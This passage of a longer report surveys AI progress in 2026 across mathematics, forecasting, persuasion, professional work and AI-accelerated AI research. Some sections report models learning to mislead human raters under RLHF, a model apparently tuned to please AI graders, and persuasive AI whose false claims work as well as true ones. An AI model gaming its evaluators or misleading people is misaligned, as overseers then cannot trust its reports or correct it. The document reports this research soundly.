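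The ranking is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because papers often mention a problem for its fame or usefulness. A count of solved problems also ignores theories, definitions and good questions, which make up much of a mathematician's contribution. In August, the evaluation group METR judged in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that discovery in mathematics had probably accelerated but that the value of the extra work was hard to measure. In some areas, the number of new papers had doubled in less than a year.

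Some of the best-known problems remain unsolved, including P versus NP, which was still open in early December 2026. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* illustrates the difference between checking and solving with a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. Anyone can add up the length of a proposed route, but after a researcher found the shortest one in 2003, it took 14 months of computing to prove no route was shorter. VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle P versus NP, because it concerns only calculations built from additions and multiplications.

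### How long AI spent in the human range

Estimating how long language models spend at human level in mathematics requires a start date and an end date. A reasonable start is 2023, when critics still mocked the best models for multiplication mistakes. The end depends on what counts as the top of human ability.

| Top of the range | When AI reached it | Time since 2023 | What the definition leaves out |
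|---|---|---|---|
| A gold medal at the Olympiad | July 2025 | about 2 years | Research, and students who solve all six problems |
| Research that takes an expert months | By June 2026 | about 3 years | Choosing a worthwhile question |
| Problems that defeated every mathematician | July to November 2026 | about 3.5 years | Human guidance, and the many problems AI still fails to solve |

The last row is closest to the standard for chess and Go, where the top of the human range is the best living player. Its end date is the most debatable. Alpöge's guidance makes the Riemann proof an imperfect example, but Claude's proof of VP ≠ VNP came three days later, so excluding the Riemann proof hardly changes the end date. A stricter definition would require AI to do everything a great mathematician does, including forming conjectures that guide others for decades. By that definition, AI may still be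 in the human range, and nobody could tell quickly when it had left.

The start date affects the estimate even more. AI Impacts measured chess from the first complete program to play at a beginner's level. Daniel Bobrow's program STUDENT solved school algebra problems in 1964, and counting from then, the crossing would take about 62 years, longer than in chess. But STUDENT could handle only a few kinds of sentences, and language models were not developed from it. The long estimate therefore includes the decades people spent looking for a method that worked, as well as the time that method took to cross the range of human ability, which is all the short estimate measures.

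The period near the top of human ability is the most relevant to the plateau view. AI took 16 months to go from an Olympiad gold medal to proving the Riemann hypothesis. The comparable stage in Go, from AlphaGo's first win against a professional to its defeat of the strongest ones, took 15 months. The similarity is partly an accident, since a teenager with a gold medal is much further from the best mathematicians than a professional Go player is from the champion. One week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, forecasters still expected it in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky that thezvi quotes.

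Progress shows no sign of stopping at the human level, but the record beyond that level covers only a few months, compared with decades in chess. The usual measure may also run out of problems. If AI keeps solving 32 of the top 100 problems every six months, the remaining 68 will last about 13 months. Progress on the list would then end, as it did in draughts, because nothing remained to solve. People or machines would need to supply new problems to show whether ability was still rising.

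### Why mathematics resembles Go, and where it differs

Mathematics has the features that let Go programs improve quickly: exact rules, an automatic check, and practice in which mistakes do no harm. Language models also trained in the same order as AlphaGo Master, starting by imitating people.

Mathematics gives a learner much less feedback than Go does. Every game of Go has a winner, but random attempts at a hard proof all fail, so developers start from a model trained on human text. They then need a steady supply of problems near the limit of the model's ability. Self-play provides this automatically in Go, but in mathematics developers need another source, such as the problem variants that AlphaProof invents.

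The check on an answer is also weaker than the check on a game. R1-Zero earned its reward for the right final number even if the reasoning was faulty, as in one or two of the cases that Yue and colleagues read by hand. Most research problems require a proof instead of a number. Lean can check a whole proof, but somebody first has to state the problem correctly in Lean. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that their models can write such proofs, but have not disclosed how much the training relied on Lean. Reinforcement learning with a verifier therefore probably produced most of the improvement.

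Mathematics also supports a narrower conclusion about human data than Go does. AlphaGo Zero discarded human games and became stronger. None of the systems behind the 2026 proofs learned mathematics from axioms alone, and some of their solutions clearly draw on methods from published papers. They started from human data, as AlphaStar did, but were not limited to the level of the people who produced it.

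Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything with a definite test, including improving AI itself. Tests are harder to come by in physics. In an early attempt there, Defector reports, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens trying to produce a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed. A better model might write a consistent theory, but only an experiment could show that the theory describes the world.

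## Forecasting, persuasion and professional work

Most skilled work can't be checked quickly and automatically the way a formal proof can. If AI stays near human level anywhere, it will probably be in this kind of work, where training depends on people's judgments.

### Learning from people's ratings

Developers usually collect those judgments by asking people to pick the better of two answers. Nobody could rate the millions of answers that training requires, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would choose. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

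$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Elo formula on a different scale. A lead of 1 means people prefer A 73 percent of the time, and a lead of 3 means 95 percent.

The language model then learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward model as its judge. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_0)$$

where $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. The KL term measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that difference. In the ideal solution, each answer's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, and the results are rescaled to add up to one.

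Suppose the original model writes an excellent answer 1 percent of the time and an ordinary one otherwise, and the excellent answer leads by 3. With $\beta = 0.5$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^6 \approx 403$, so the trained model writes it 80 percent of the time. This works even if none of the raters could write such an answer. But if they can't tell the two apart, the lead is zero and the excellent answer stays at 1 percent. If they prefer a fluent mistake, training makes the mistake more common.

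Silver and Sutton argue that human judges put an "impenetrable ceiling" on an AI's performance. That ceiling is set by the best work the judges can recognize, which may be well above what they can produce.

OpenAI tested in 2023 whether a weak judge holds back a strong model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human judges. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labeled examples, often wrongly, and the much stronger GPT-4 learned from its labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two the student recovered:

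$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent, and a student trained on correct labels 90 percent, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied every mistake would recover none. On language tasks, GPT-4 reached about the level of GPT-3.5 when the training method encouraged it to trust its own confident answers over the teacher's. Ordinary training did worst at predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, recovering only about a tenth of the gap. Chatbot developers would most need it to work on this task, because it is the one reward models perform.

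Later research found that models can help people evaluate AI work but can also mislead them about it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval. The models got better at convincing people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, but no better at the tasks. Ratings can therefore keep rising after the work has stopped improving.

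### Forecasting

Forecasts can be verified, but it takes time. The website Metaculus runs contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Each bot is a program that gives a question and recent news to one or more language models. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked both teams 99 questions on subjects from elections to car sales, and hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. For yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' probabilities.

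The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the teams gave to what eventually happened:

$$\text{score} = 100 \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

Suppose the professionals give an event an 80 percent chance and the bots give it 60. If the event happens, the bots score $100\ln(0.6/0.8) \approx -29$. If it doesn't, they score $100\ln(0.4/0.2) \approx +69$. When the true chance is 80 percent, the bots lose about 9 points per question on average, so a team can't gain in the long run by misstating what it believes.

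| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

*The last interval is calculated from the published p-value of 0.935.*

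The 20-point gap between professionals and bots in spring 2025 is about as large as it would be if the professionals knew that every event had an 80 percent chance and the bots always gave 50 percent. A year later the gap had nearly disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' remaining lead could easily be luck, as could the small change since spring 2026.

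A flat year is weak evidence of a plateau, especially when the confidence intervals are 20 points wide. Anyone looking at the first four seasons could have concluded that the bots had stalled below human level, and Metaculus saw no clear trend in mid-2025.

The results since then don't settle whether the bots are leveling off near the professionals' level or passing them. Individual rankings suggest the bots are still improving. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. The bot team also benefits from averaging. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots made the average worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

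In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. AI systems came first, second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the previous Cup, people took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects the rankings. The ten-against-ten contest is better evidence, and the professionals have not yet lost it.

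Even a bot that far surpassed people might lead them only narrowly in these scores. If an event has an 80 percent chance and the professionals say 75, a perfect forecaster beats them by only 0.7 points per question on average. Much of the future is unpredictable for everyone, so a score near zero could mean that both teams are close to the limit of what anyone can know. Draughts programs reached a similar limit when they achieved perfect play. The human standard is also changing, since top forecasters already use AI for research, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

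Bots can also rely on human forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. But some of the questions come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome, and a bot can score well by repeating that price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This objection doesn't apply to the Metaculus team contest in the same way, because the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

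Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the claim of parity and says that language models have not equaled superforecasters in the company's work for clients. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and admits that its sample is small. *Not So Fast* also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead no longer exists.

Slow feedback hinders bots less than people. A developer can give a bot only the news from before some past event, compare its forecast with the outcome, change its instructions and run the same question again. A person can't forget the outcome and try again. This method of testing bots works best for familiar kinds of short-term questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, researchers say that AI probably remains worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock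 market crash. Nobody has tested AI forecasts that look decades ahead, because the outcomes aren't known yet.

### Persuasion

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with people who argue professionally or competitively. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

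The researchers gave the human experts favorable conditions. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for changing minds. Later, 43 practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

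| Persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

*The lead over the coached debaters comes from one study, and the other figures combine three.*

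No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. The canvassers also competed with an AI to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which their company had worked for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, and its conversations contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. Across the groups of people and AI systems, the number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

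Length alone is not enough to make AI persuasive, however. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. Its persuasive effect fell sharply when it could not use evidence and counterarguments. Telling it to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies but preserved at least half the effect.

Persuasion is an example of what Vinge called weak superhumanity. Per message, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, but it surpassed them because it could write far more. AI could therefore be superhuman at persuasion even if the quality of its arguments plateaued.

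The same experiments show how human ratings can mislead, since listeners like these would reward a model for inventing evidence. False claims persuaded them about as well as true ones, and whether they thought they had been lied to had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

Both effects mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

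Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports an even smaller effect in everyday use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. These effects equal 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

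The covert experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show that AI has stopped at human level. It shows that superhuman skill in conversation has little effect if the conversation rarely happens. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, found no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies and treats this as a warning about other work that is hard to check. The warning is reasonable for forecasts of AI's influence, but the direct comparison with human experts is better evidence of its ability.

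### Professional work

The results are very different for work that an employer would pay for. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Reviewers graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center, so even on one task, whether a model is human-level depends on which human sets the standard.

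In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts instead of trying alternatives, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. These failures had little to do with missing facts. The models' preference for their own output also matters for training, because a model that can't recognize better work can't teach itself or another model to produce it.

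These results come from one organization, whose staff know exactly what they want from a report. In broader tests, too, models rarely finish professional work to a high standard. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses projects from freelance websites, the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of projects acceptably in late 2025 and still less than 5 percent in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. On a separate test of 91 office tasks, Claude Fable 5 led but fully solved only 3 percent. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* adds that stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that emerge only from reading several sources together.

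Scores that count only perfect work can hide progress. If a project has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 70 percent of the time, it completes fewer than one project in a thousand. At 84 percent it completes 3 in 100, and at 97 percent more than half. A model could therefore improve steadily for years while its success rate stays near zero, then appear to cross the human range suddenly.

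Developers report better results on their own tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional assignments that gives partial credit, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Epoch's reviewers put Astra 17 points behind Fable on their own test. The tests use different tasks, so both rankings could be correct. Another possible explanation, from thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, is that Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's opinion, but it is the failure we would expect from a model that learns from an imperfect judge.

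### When "human level" names no single period

AI in 2026 is far above people at some tasks and below them at others.

| Task | Human standard | AI's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proving open conjectures | The best mathematicians | Above |
| Changing minds by text | Champion debaters | Above, because it writes more |
| Short-term forecasting | Ten professionals | About equal |
| Fantasy football | Average player | About equal |
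| Fantasy football | Top 1,000 players | Below |
| Research tasks at Epoch | An employee | Below |

The fantasy football rows come from Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026). Seven teams that followed chatbots' advice averaged 499 points over eight rounds, compared with 502 for the average human team and about 75 more for the top 1,000. A model built for the game had finished in the top 0.5 percent the season before.

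The rows involve different systems, but a single model can be just as uneven. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes Fable 5.2 as "Jagged AGI", meaning that it matches experts at many computer tasks but falls well behind people in important parts of others. In one trial, the model worked out how to turn a small keyboard into a game console, without instructions or help, and wrote six games for it.

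Suppose AI takes three years to cross the human range in each of ten skills, and enters the range in a new skill every year. Each crossing is short, but AI is within the human range in at least one skill for twelve years. Human level is a waypoint for someone who follows a single skill, but an employer whose staff need all ten can't replace them with AI until the twelfth year. So anyone estimating how long AI stays at human level has to specify the task and the human standard.

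### Why some work lags behind

One possible reason for the weak results at Epoch is that no program can score a research report, so developers can't reward good reports as they reward correct proofs. The models may also have lacked data, because the web contains finished reports but few records of the drafts and discarded ideas behind them. Or they may have had too little time, in which case later versions will improve without any change of method.

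The models chose their own output over better human work that they had been shown, which suggests that missing data isn't the whole explanation. This is a failure of judgment, as the verifier explanation predicts, although a lack of examples of good judgment could also produce it. In fantasy football, however, missing information is clearly part of the problem. Builders of forecasting models and a former champion told Reuters that the hardest thing to predict is whether a player will be on the field.

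Persuasion is harder to explain by the availability of a verifier alone. Hackenburg and colleagues gave general-purpose models a written strategy but did not train them on changes in people's opinions. Even at human speed, the models argued as well as coached champions. Imitation and general training can apparently bring a model to about the level of the best humans at some tasks without a dedicated verifier, though going well beyond that level may still require one.

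Forecasting best supports the view that models need more time. The bots trailed badly for four seasons and then almost caught up within a year. But forecasting has definite outcomes that developers can use to improve their bots, so this progress fits the verifier explanation too.

Giving each new generation of models the same hand-graded tasks would help distinguish these explanations. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposed regular checks of this kind. If scores rise along with those in mathematics, the models mainly needed time. If they rise only after developers supply records of how experts work, the models lacked data. If they stay flat for several generations while scores on checkable tasks keep rising, that would be the clearest evidence yet of a plateau, most likely caused by the lack of a verifier.

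## AI systems doing AI research in 2026

A program can score some AI research tasks, such as making training code run faster, but not others, such as deciding which idea to spend a month testing. Using AI for this research is also the closest anyone has come to the loop that the seed AI writers described, because each better model helps build the next.

### How the loop works in a laboratory

Suppose a researcher suspects that a different mix of training data would make a model better at physics. She explains the idea to an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and use other software. The agent writes the code, launches a small training run, monitors it for faults and reports the results. She decides whether any improvement is real and worth testing at a larger scale. If the larger test confirms it, developers use the new mix to train the next model, which then works as a better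 agent.

AI therefore improves the process that makes AI, as in the seed AI design. Many copies of several models work under human direction to change the code, data and methods that will produce a successor, whereas a seed AI is one program that rewrites its own code. The models usually have to run an experiment, often a large one, to tell whether a change to training helps, so More's point about fast minds waiting for results still applies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. That suggests a round of improvement takes a month or more, whereas Vinge's entire hard takeoff takes less than 100 hours.

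In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day into the company's software as in 2024, because Claude wrote much of it while the engineer directed and reviewed its work. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

### The length of task AI can complete

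METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time $t$, the model's chance of completing it is

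$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula, with the length of the task in place of the opponent's rating. A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a $\beta$ of 1 completes 80 percent of 2-hour tasks, 50 percent of 8-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks. The hours describe how hard the task is for people. The model itself usually finishes several times faster when it succeeds.

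Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. METR's older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks, and progress shows no sign of slowing at that level.

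A 27-hour horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee for three days. The people in METR's tests came to each task with little background, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knows the project might need far less time. The older tasks were also self-contained and had clear criteria for success. METR found that agents score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

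In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI reports how often agents complete its researchers' real tasks without help, for two ranges of task length. If we take the midpoint of each range, 3 and 6 hours, we can fit METR's curve to the success rates and estimate time horizons for OpenAI's own work.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
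| Estimated length at which half succeed | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Estimated length at which 80% succeed | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

*The last two rows are calculated from the first two and are rough, especially the 80 percent figures, which lie far outside the measured range.*

The 50 percent horizon on this work is less than a tenth of METR's 27 hours, but it doubled about every five months. The 80 percent horizon hardly changed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. He argues that the gap between these figures and benchmark-based forecasts is widening.

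Both trends can be real. An agent that succeeds on half of its long tasks is very useful to someone who can check the results and discard the failures. But a laboratory that wants to leave agents alone for weeks needs them to be reliable, because one unnoticed mistake can spoil all the work that depends on it. On this evidence, agents have become useful for checked work much faster than for long unsupervised work.

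### How much faster Anthropic's research has become

A model can complete long tasks without making the whole laboratory faster, so METR also tried to measure the speed of research directly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training methods, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to the extracts that Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

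The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress on this index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

Overall, METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate depends on the method used.

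| Evidence | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| After allowing for one unusually large training run | 1.4 |
| Staff members' estimates of their own productivity | about 12 |

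Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The other figure of 1.4 comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, whose argument Rodriguez summarizes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, and that such runs tend to produce a single jump in ability. A jump near the start of the later period would make the trend over the whole period look steeper.

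METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but considers this judgment very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR is confident that a faster increase in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. These explanations partly overlap because AI assistance is expensive. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the heaviest tenth each used at least $23,000 worth.

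Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said publishing the details could help other companies go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic while depending on the company for access. METR took no payment and criticized Anthropic's conclusions, which is some evidence of independence, but readers still have to trust its judgment of data they can't see.

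One of those disagreements was over whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold it had set for itself, two years of progress in one year. In August the company said its models had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to Rodriguez. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so nobody could say whether the true figure was above or below 2. Anthropic has since stated in its stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

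The employees' estimate of 12 is compatible with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI does 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total time falls to $0.45 + 0.55/12 \approx 0.50$ of the original, so progress only doubles. Waiting for a large training run could be part of the unchanged 45 percent. People may also misjudge their own productivity, and the estimate comes partly from informal polls.

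METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to estimate how much a researcher's total output rises when they produce eight times as much code. In every model, output more than doubled, but only on the assumption that each line is as useful as before, which Anthropic itself doubts. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

Randomized experiments provide firmer evidence, though on a smaller scale. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that some of the same developers took 18 percent less time with newer tools. The confidence interval ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more, and METR warned that the second study's sample of developers and tasks was skewed.

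A later METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two models rather than AI with no AI. People had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Everyone did the same task, so nobody could improve their results by choosing easier work. But this was a single task that a computer can score, the kind of work on which AI should help most.

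### Choosing experiments and judging ideas

A laboratory can run far more experiments than before and still waste them on poor ideas. Researchers call the ability to choose good ideas "research taste", and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of it with eight open-ended AI research tasks. In each task, the person or model being tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison.

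Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as human experts, when compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. For example, a model is 2.3 times as efficient if its experiments use 100 processor hours to reach a result as good as one that took an expert's experiments 230 hours. This is a high standard, like Cunningham's "super-strong" grade, because different experts can be best at different tasks.

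The best models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Projecting that rate backward puts them at less than a quarter of the best experts' efficiency in December and level with the experts around the middle of 2026. They later reached more than twice the experts' efficiency. The trend is short and covers only eight tasks, but it resembles those in Go and mathematics, where AI passed the human level without a pause.

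Models do much worse when they have to judge an idea without running an experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. Random guessing would match or beat the best model's score about 4 percent of the time, so even that model showed little sign of skill. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) repeated the test in November with three newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.

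In TasteVal, a model sees the result of a bad idea and can change course before the next experiment, whereas in TASTE it gets one guess and no feedback. TASTE's answer key is also expert opinion, so it can penalize a model for being right, as Cunningham noted of such tests. This is unlikely to explain the models' near-chance scores, though, because people agree with the key 77 percent of the time and so evidently share a standard that the models have not learned.

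"Shadow evaluations" tested whether a model could carry a whole project from question to paper. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote papers on two questions that human researchers were already studying but had not published on, so it could not have found the answers in its training data. The researchers reviewed the papers on their own questions and rejected both. Few reviewers could have known the subjects better. But two papers are a tiny sample. If half of such papers deserved acceptance, both would still be rejected a quarter of the time. Opus 4.8 is also older than the model that did so well on TasteVal.

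METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, but its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Automatic checks make a skill easier to train, and their absence explains much of this pattern, but not all of it. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models, even though developers can test such software automatically. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives a success rate of 69 percent for communication, which is much harder to check. The tasks probably differed in length and difficulty, and a large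 software system may require background knowledge that an agent lacks.

### Which epoch the evidence fits

In the third of the epochs Yudkowsky described in 2002, people still supply nearly all the creativity. In the fourth, the AI makes the same kinds of improvement as people but contributes less than they do. Judging by the evidence from 2026, different parts of AI research are in different epochs.

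| Part of AI research | Evidence | Closest epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Claude writes much of Anthropic's, while engineers direct and review | Third |
| Tasks of a few hours at OpenAI | Agents complete nearly half without help | Fourth |
| Designing experiments for a set question | Opus 5.5 surpasses the best expert attempts | Beyond the fourth |
| Choosing between ideas and writing papers | Scores near chance on TASTE, and two rejected papers | Third |

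The third epoch best describes the laboratories as a whole, though parts of the fourth are already present. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. OpenAI also says that humans remain central. But according to Rodriguez, the share of Anthropic's research work that Claude does from start to finish, under human supervision, rose from almost none early in 2026 to about a quarter by August.

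Yudkowsky's epochs don't fit current AI research in one respect, because he expected an AI to get better at improving itself as it came to understand how its parts produce intelligence. Laboratories can now make progress without that understanding, by trying many changes and keeping those that raise a score. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had emerged because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." An AI with enough computing power to keep testing can therefore contribute a great deal to its successor while knowing little about why its own design works.

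AI can also speed up research without being able to do it alone. Suppose a project requires 50 hours of coding and 50 hours of planning and judgment. If AI reduces the coding to almost nothing, the project takes about half as long, but people still have to do the planning and judgment. A system that did everything alone at half the speed of a human team would slow research down, but it would be much closer to a seed AI.

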